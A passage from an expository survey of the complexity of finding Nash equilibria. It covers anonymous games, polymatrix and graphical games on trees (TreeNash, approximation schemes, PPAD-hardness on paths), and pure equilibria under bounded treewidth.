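The construction then splits $s$ into two copies with the same payoffs. A player's total probability on the copies stays close to the label, and how the player divides it between them can encode a number. Tiny changes to the payoffs make each player respond to the others' numbers as in a *polymatrix game*, where each player plays a separate two-player game with every other player and receives the sum of the payoffs. Finding an approximate equilibrium of a polymatrix game is PPAD-complete.

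For errors of $1/n$, Liu needs labels that are easier to tell apart. With three strategies, each player has two free probabilities, so the labels can be points on a square grid. To single out one of $m$ players, a payoff has to use a polynomial that vanishes at all the other labels. Its degree would be about $m$ if the labels lay on a line, but about $\sqrt m$ is enough on a grid, because the polynomial only has to select a row and a column.

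The payoffs then grow only to about $2^{\sqrt m\log m}$. Adding dummy players until $n$ is a power of that number makes $1/n$ smaller than the incentives that remain after rescaling. Since $m$ is about $(\log n)^2$, up to smaller factors, a running time of $2^m$ becomes $n^{\log n}$. The birthday repetition reduction for bimatrix games relies on the same square root.

A player with two strategies has only one free probability, which cannot encode both a label and a number. Liu therefore encodes each number in a pair of players and adds a third player to cancel the pair's effect on later labels. With this construction, Liu proves that finding a Nash equilibrium to within an exponentially small error is PPAD-complete, even when one of the two strategies always has a payoff of 1/2.

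### Exact equilibria and FIXP

Exact solutions are also difficult because equilibrium probabilities can be irrational, including in anonymous games. Goldberg and Turchetta found an anonymous game with three players, two strategies and rational payoffs that has no rational equilibrium. PPAD covers only problems whose solutions can be written down exactly, so Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced another class, *FIXP*. It contains the problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of a continuous function computed by a circuit that adds, subtracts, multiplies, divides and takes minima and maxima. If the circuit may multiply only by constants and may not divide, the class equals PPAD.

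Finding an exact equilibrium of a general game with three or more players is FIXP-complete. Liu proved the same for anonymous games with three strategies, so anonymity does not lower the complexity of the exact problem. The proof uses the method of the driving example, with payoffs that force every label to hold exactly. Each solution of the circuit then corresponds to exactly one equilibrium of the game.

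Finding strategies within a given distance of an exact equilibrium is also as hard for these games as for general games, if the distance is part of the input. The PTAS does not solve this problem, because an ε-equilibrium can be far from every exact equilibrium.

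## Games on trees

In a *graphical game*, as in the random games on networks, each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of their neighbours. In an anonymous game, by contrast, every player affects every other, and it does not matter who is who. *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2001) introduced graphical games with examples such as salespeople who compete only with those in neighbouring regions. A game with 100 players, each with two actions and three neighbours, can be described by 1,600 payoffs.

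In a polymatrix game, a special case of a graphical game, each player plays a separate two-player game against each neighbour, uses the same action in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. Describing the payoffs of a player with two actions and 20 neighbours then takes 80 numbers, instead of about two million in a general graphical game.

Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even if every player has two actions and at most three neighbours, so the algorithms below require the network to be simple as well. The simplest connected networks are *trees*, which contain no cycles. A bimatrix game is a game on a tree with a single link, so a tree can make finding an equilibrium easier only if the number of actions per player stays small.

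### From the leaves to the root and back

Kearns and colleagues' algorithm, TreeNash, uses the fact that fixing one player's strategy splits the tree into independent parts. It takes any player as the root. Every other player $V$ has one neighbour $W$ towards the root, and the players on the far side of $V$ affect $W$ only through $V$. Each player has two actions, so a single probability, written as the lower-case letter of the player's name, describes their strategy.

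The algorithm works from the leaves to the root. For each player $V$ with parent $W$, it builds a table of all pairs $(w,v)$ such that, if $W$ plays $w$, then $V$ can play $v$ while $V$ and all its descendants are in equilibrium. If $V$ is a leaf, this means only that $v$ is a best response to $w$. Otherwise, let $U_1,\dots,U_k$ be the children of $V$. The pair $(w,v)$ belongs in the table if there are strategies $u_1,\dots,u_k$ such that each pair $(v,u_i)$ is in the table of $U_i$, and $v$ is a best response to $w$ and all the $u_i$ together. The algorithm stores these $u_i$ with the pair as a *witness*.

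At the root, the algorithm looks for a strategy that is a best response to some choice of strategies the neighbours' tables allow. Such a strategy exists because the game has an equilibrium. The algorithm then goes back towards the leaves, reading off each player's witness for the strategies already chosen.

Take three players on a path, $U$–$V$–$W$, who each show heads or tails:

- $U$ earns 1 for showing the same side as $V$.
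- $V$ earns 1 for showing a different side from $U$, plus 2 for showing the same side as $W$.
- $W$ earns 1 for heads when $V$ shows tails, and 2 for tails when $V$ shows heads.

Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be the probabilities that $U$, $V$ and $W$ play heads, and let $W$ be the root. In the table for $U$, $u=0$ if $v<1/2$, $u=1$ if $v>1/2$, and $u$ can take any value if $v=1/2$.

Heads earns $V$ an expected $(1-u)+2w$ and tails earns $u+2(1-w)$, so $V$ is willing to mix only if $w=(1+2u)/4$. Combining this with the table for $U$ gives the table for $V$:

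| $w$ | Possible $v$ | Witness $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | anything from 0 to 1/2 | 0 |
| between 1/4 and 3/4 | 1/2 | $2w-1/2$ |
| 3/4 | anything from 1/2 to 1 | 1 |
| above 3/4 | 1 | 1 |

Heads earns $W$ an expected $1-v$ and tails earns $2v$. If $v<1/3$, $W$ always shows heads, but the only value of $v$ in the table at $w=1$ is $1$. If $v>1/3$, $W$ always shows tails, but the only value at $w=0$ is $0$. That leaves $v=1/3$, which appears only at $w=1/4$, with witness $u=0$. So in the only equilibrium, $U$ always shows tails, $V$ shows heads with probability $1/3$, and $W$ shows heads with probability $1/4$.

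### Rounding to a grid

The tables contain a continuum of pairs, so a computer needs a finite way to store them. Kearns and colleagues restrict probabilities to a grid of multiples of a small number $\tau$, which leaves about $1/\tau^2$ entries per table. The algorithm must accept approximate best responses, because the grid may contain no exact equilibrium. With $\tau=1/10$, the example has no exact equilibrium on the grid, but at $u=0$, $v=0.3$ and $w=0.2$ no player can gain more than 0.08 by deviating.

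The grid must be finer when players have more neighbours. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a player has $k$ neighbours, and everyone moves from an exact equilibrium to the nearest point on a grid with spacing $\tau$. Each probability changes by at most $\tau/2$. The player's best-response payoff then changes by at most $k\tau/2$ and their actual payoff by at most $(k+1)\tau/2$, so their regret is at most $(k+\tfrac12)\tau$. A spacing of about $\varepsilon/k$ is therefore enough for an ε-equilibrium. Kearns and colleagues had proved only a bound that grows exponentially with $k$, and Luis Ortiz later obtained one that is linear in $k$.

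The running time grows only linearly with the number of players. The slowest step is the search for witnesses, which tries every combination of the neighbours' grid strategies. A player with $k$ neighbours has roughly $(k/\varepsilon)^k$ combinations, which is more than $10^{46}$ for 20 neighbours and $\varepsilon=0.1$. In a polymatrix game, 80 numbers describe this player's payoffs, so the search is exponential in the size of the input.

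Ortiz and Irfan (2016), in *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations*, removed this exponential cost. In a polymatrix game, a player's best response depends on the neighbours only through the total payoff that each action earns. Their algorithm therefore goes through the neighbours one at a time and keeps a running total for each action, rounded to a second grid. It does not need to remember which strategies produced the total, except to read the solution back at the end. With $m$ actions per player, it takes time

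$$n\left(\frac{mk}{\varepsilon}\right)^{O(m)}$$

for $n$ players. This is an FPTAS if $m$ is bounded by a constant, and the analysis also assumes that payoffs on each link vary by at most a constant when each player's total payoff lies between 0 and 1. A similar method works for graphical games on trees. It averages a player's payoff table over one neighbour at a time and rounds after each step, which takes time polynomial in the size of the table. There is no FPTAS for an unlimited number of actions unless every PPAD problem is easy, because that would cover all bimatrix games.

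For games with many actions, Barman, Ligett and Piliouras (2015), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Tree Polymatrix Games*, gave a randomised algorithm with expected running time

$$m^{O\left(\frac{\log m\,(\log m+\log n+\log(1/\varepsilon))}{\varepsilon^4}\right)},$$

which is quasi-polynomial for fixed ε. Instead of a grid, it uses the short lists of actions that are enough for an ε-equilibrium in any game with many players, with lengths of order $\log m+\log n$ for fixed ε.

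To find a witness for a player with many neighbours, the algorithm solves a linear program in which each neighbour may use a weighted mixture of the strategies in their table. It then draws one strategy for each neighbour at random, using these weights as probabilities. The random errors nearly cancel if no single neighbour has much effect on the player's payoff, so Barman and colleagues assume that a player with $d$ neighbours earns at most about $1/d$ from each link. This is a stronger assumption than Ortiz and Irfan's. For a player with few neighbours, the algorithm tries all combinations.

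With a constant number of actions, this algorithm is a PTAS, but the exponent of $n$ is of order $1/\varepsilon^4$. With many actions, it takes quasi-polynomial time, and Rubinstein's lower bound for bimatrix games suggests that no algorithm can do much better.

### Exact tables that grow exponentially

In the coin example, exact tables are easy to store. The table for $U$ has three line segments, and the table for $V$ has five. Three of the five come from the table for $U$, with each $u$ replaced by the value $w=(1+2u)/4$ at which $V$ is indifferent. The other two cover the cases where $V$ always shows heads or always shows tails. On a longer path, each additional player's table is likewise a transformed copy of the previous table plus a few segments.

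A player with several neighbours on the far side has to combine their tables. Suppose $V$ earned 1 for showing the *same* side as $U$. For every $w$ between 1/4 and 3/4, the table for $V$ would then allow $v$ to be 0, 1/2 or 1. If two such pairs of players were attached to $W$, the same $w$ would allow nine combinations, and each could impose a different condition on the next player. Every further branch can multiply the number of combinations again.

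The original version of TreeNash with exact tables takes exponential time. In a companion paper, *An Efficient, Exact Algorithm for Solving Tree-Structured Graphical Games* (2001), Littman, Kearns and Singh claimed to find a single exact equilibrium efficiently. Five years later, in *Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games on Trees Revisited*, Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg showed that this algorithm was wrong and that the natural correction can take exponential time. They also proved that no algorithm of this type can avoid exponential time, even on trees where each player has a bounded number of neighbours. For two actions per player, their corrected algorithm finds all equilibria in quadratic time on a path, and in polynomial time on any network where each player has at most two neighbours.

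Elkind and colleagues described the boundary in terms of *pathwidth*, which measures how closely a network resembles a path. It is defined using sequences of groups of players in which any two neighbours appear together in at least one group and each player's groups are consecutive. The width of a sequence is the size of its largest group minus 1, and the pathwidth is the smallest width possible. A path has pathwidth 1, since its groups can be the pairs of neighbours. A *caterpillar*, which is a path with extra leaves attached, also has pathwidth 1. The trees that force exponentially large tables have pathwidth 2.

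On networks with cycles, Elkind and colleagues found that computing an equilibrium is PPAD-complete at constant pathwidth (at most four in their proof), even with two actions and at most three neighbours per player. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani later questioned this proof in *Tree Polymatrix Games are PPAD-hard* because it works only with the values 0 and 1. Expected payoffs vary continuously, so they cannot jump as a Boolean circuit's output does. Other proofs, including Mehta's for low-rank games, solve this problem by averaging several copies of the circuit. Deligkas and colleagues thought that averaging would probably repair Elkind and colleagues' proof too, though perhaps with a pathwidth above four.

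### Exact equilibria on trees are hard

Elkind and colleagues' lower bound applies only to algorithms that build tables like those of TreeNash, so a different kind of algorithm might still have solved tree games exactly and efficiently. In 2020, Deligkas and colleagues proved that finding an exact equilibrium of a polymatrix game is PPAD-hard even on a caterpillar with at most 20 actions per player, which makes such an algorithm very unlikely in general. *Path Polymatrix Games are PPAD-hard* extends the result to paths with at most 400 actions per player.

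The proof starts from Mehta's theorem that finding a fixed point of a function of two coordinates computed by an arithmetic circuit is PPAD-hard. Earlier reductions used one player per gate, which produces a network with many cycles. Deligkas and colleagues instead use one player per level of the circuit, so the levels form a path. A player with a constant number of actions can represent only a constant number of values, so the circuit can hold only that many at once. They rewrite the circuit to use eight values by storing many bits as the digits of a single number. Two more values carry the circuit's output back to its input, for a total of ten.

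Each value is the probability of the first action in a pair, so ten values need 20 actions. The level's player also plays a high-stakes game of hide-and-seek against an extra neighbour, attached as a leaf, who wins by naming the pair that the level's player uses. In equilibrium, the level's player therefore gives each pair a total probability of exactly 1/10.

A middle player between each level and the next enforces the gates. Suppose a value $a$ on the next level should equal $b+c$, where $b$ and $c$ are on the current level. The middle player earns $a$ from one action and $b+c$ from a second. The next level's player earns more by lowering $a$ when the middle player chooses the first action, and by raising it when the middle player chooses the second. If $a$ were larger than $b+c$, the middle player would choose the first action and the next level's player would reduce $a$ to 0, a contradiction.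 If $a$ were smaller, the middle player would choose the second action and the next level's player would raise $a$ to its cap of 1/10. So $a$ equals $b+c$, or 1/10 if $b+c$ is larger than that.

To turn the caterpillar into a path, the proof merges each player on the main path with the leaf attached to the next player on that path. The merged player chooses an action for both, so it has $20\times20=400$ actions.

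These theorems are consistent with Ortiz and Irfan's FPTAS. As in games of constant rank, the hard part is computing the late digits of a few numbers, which an approximate equilibrium does not determine.

The cases between these results appear to remain open:

| Network | Exact equilibrium of a polymatrix game |
|---|---|
| path, two actions | polynomial time |
| path, 3 to 399 actions | open |
| path, 400 actions | PPAD-hard |
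| tree, 2 to 19 actions | open |
| tree, 20 actions | PPAD-hard |

The question about two-action trees, which Littman and colleagues thought they had answered in 2001, is therefore still open. Elkind and colleagues' hardness result does not settle it, because that result requires networks with cycles.

On general networks, even approximate equilibria of two-action polymatrix games are hard to find. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a 0.191-equilibrium when each player's total payoff lies between 0 and 1, and cites an earlier result that finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every ε below about 0.088. For well-supported equilibria, the boundary between easy and hard is exactly 1/3. In two-action graphical games, finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/2. Players can reach a 1/2-equilibrium by each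 tossing a fair coin. However, Yang Cai and Daskalakis showed that equilibria of polymatrix games are easy to find on any network if the game on every link is zero-sum.

### Pure equilibria and treewidth

If each player has $\alpha$ strategies and uses only pure ones, the TreeNash tables have at most $\alpha^2$ entries each, so the algorithm decides exactly whether a tree game has a pure equilibrium. On general networks this problem is NP-complete, even when each player has two strategies and at most three neighbours.

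The method extends to networks that are close to trees. *Treewidth* is defined like pathwidth, except that the groups form a tree instead of a row, and the groups containing any given player must be connected in that tree. Trees have treewidth 1 and cycles have treewidth 2. The algorithm works through the groups from the leaves of this tree to its root, recording for each group which combinations of strategies are compatible with the players already processed.

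To check that a player does not want to deviate, the algorithm needs the strategies of all their neighbours, who may be in different groups. The standard solution is to store the neighbours' strategies too. If no player has more than Δ neighbours, this takes time $\alpha^{(\Delta+1)t}$ on a network of treewidth $t$, up to factors polynomial in the size of the game.

*Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games and Treewidth* (Antonis Thomas and Jan van Leeuwen, 2015) claimed to reduce this to $\alpha^t$. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited* (Lampis and Lu, July 2026) showed that the claim is wrong. For each player in a group, the 2015 algorithm stores a best response to the neighbours it has already dropped, but a best response also depends on neighbours who have not yet appeared.

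Lampis and Lu give a counterexample with four players who have two strategies each. If players 1 and 4 choose the same strategy, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 2. If players 1 and 4 choose different strategies, players 2 and 3 swap roles. Players 2 and 3 therefore always play matching pennies, so the game has no pure equilibrium. When the algorithm drops player 1, it records no restriction on players 2 and 3, because their preferences also depend on player 4's choice. By the time it reaches player 4, it has discarded player 1's choice, and it wrongly reports an equilibrium.

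A better algorithm probably cannot achieve the claimed time either. Lampis and Lu build a game that encodes the problem of finding a *clique*, a set of $k$ vertices in a graph that are all linked to one another. For each vertex of the clique, about $\log_2 N$ players choose one of $N$ candidates in binary. For each pair of vertices, one player checks whether the two are linked, and two more play matching pennies unless the check succeeds. The game has a pure equilibrium exactly when such a clique exists.

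Every link in this game involves a checker or a checker's companion. There are at most $3k^2$ of these players, so the treewidth is at most $3k^2$ for every $N$. An algorithm with running time $\alpha^t$ would find cliques in time $2^{3k^2}$ times a fixed polynomial in $N$, if $k$ is small compared with $\log N$. Complexity theorists believe that no algorithm finds cliques in time of this form, where the exponent of $N$ does not depend on $k$. ETH implied this, but ETH has been refuted. The refutation removes that argument but does not prove that such an algorithm exists.

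Lampis and Lu also improved the standard algorithm. In a row of groups, each player's neighbours divide into those who have already appeared and those still to come, and the algorithm needs to store only the smaller set. This lowers the exponent from $(\Delta+1)$ times the pathwidth to $\lfloor\Delta/2+1\rfloor$ times the pathwidth. With two strategies and seven neighbours per player and a pathwidth of 5, the main factor in the running time falls from $2^{40}$, about a trillion, to $2^{20}$, about a million. On a tree of groups, the exponent falls only to $\lfloor 2\Delta/3+1\rfloor$ times the treewidth, because three branches can meet at one group and each can contain a third of a player's neighbours.

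For odd Δ, the pathwidth bound is optimal if satisfiability requires about $2^{p}$ time on formulas of pathwidth $p$. The fast 3-SAT algorithms of 2026 do not refute this assumption, because their speedup depends on the number of variables, which can be far larger than the pathwidth. It is open whether the exponent for treewidth can also be reduced to about half of Δ.
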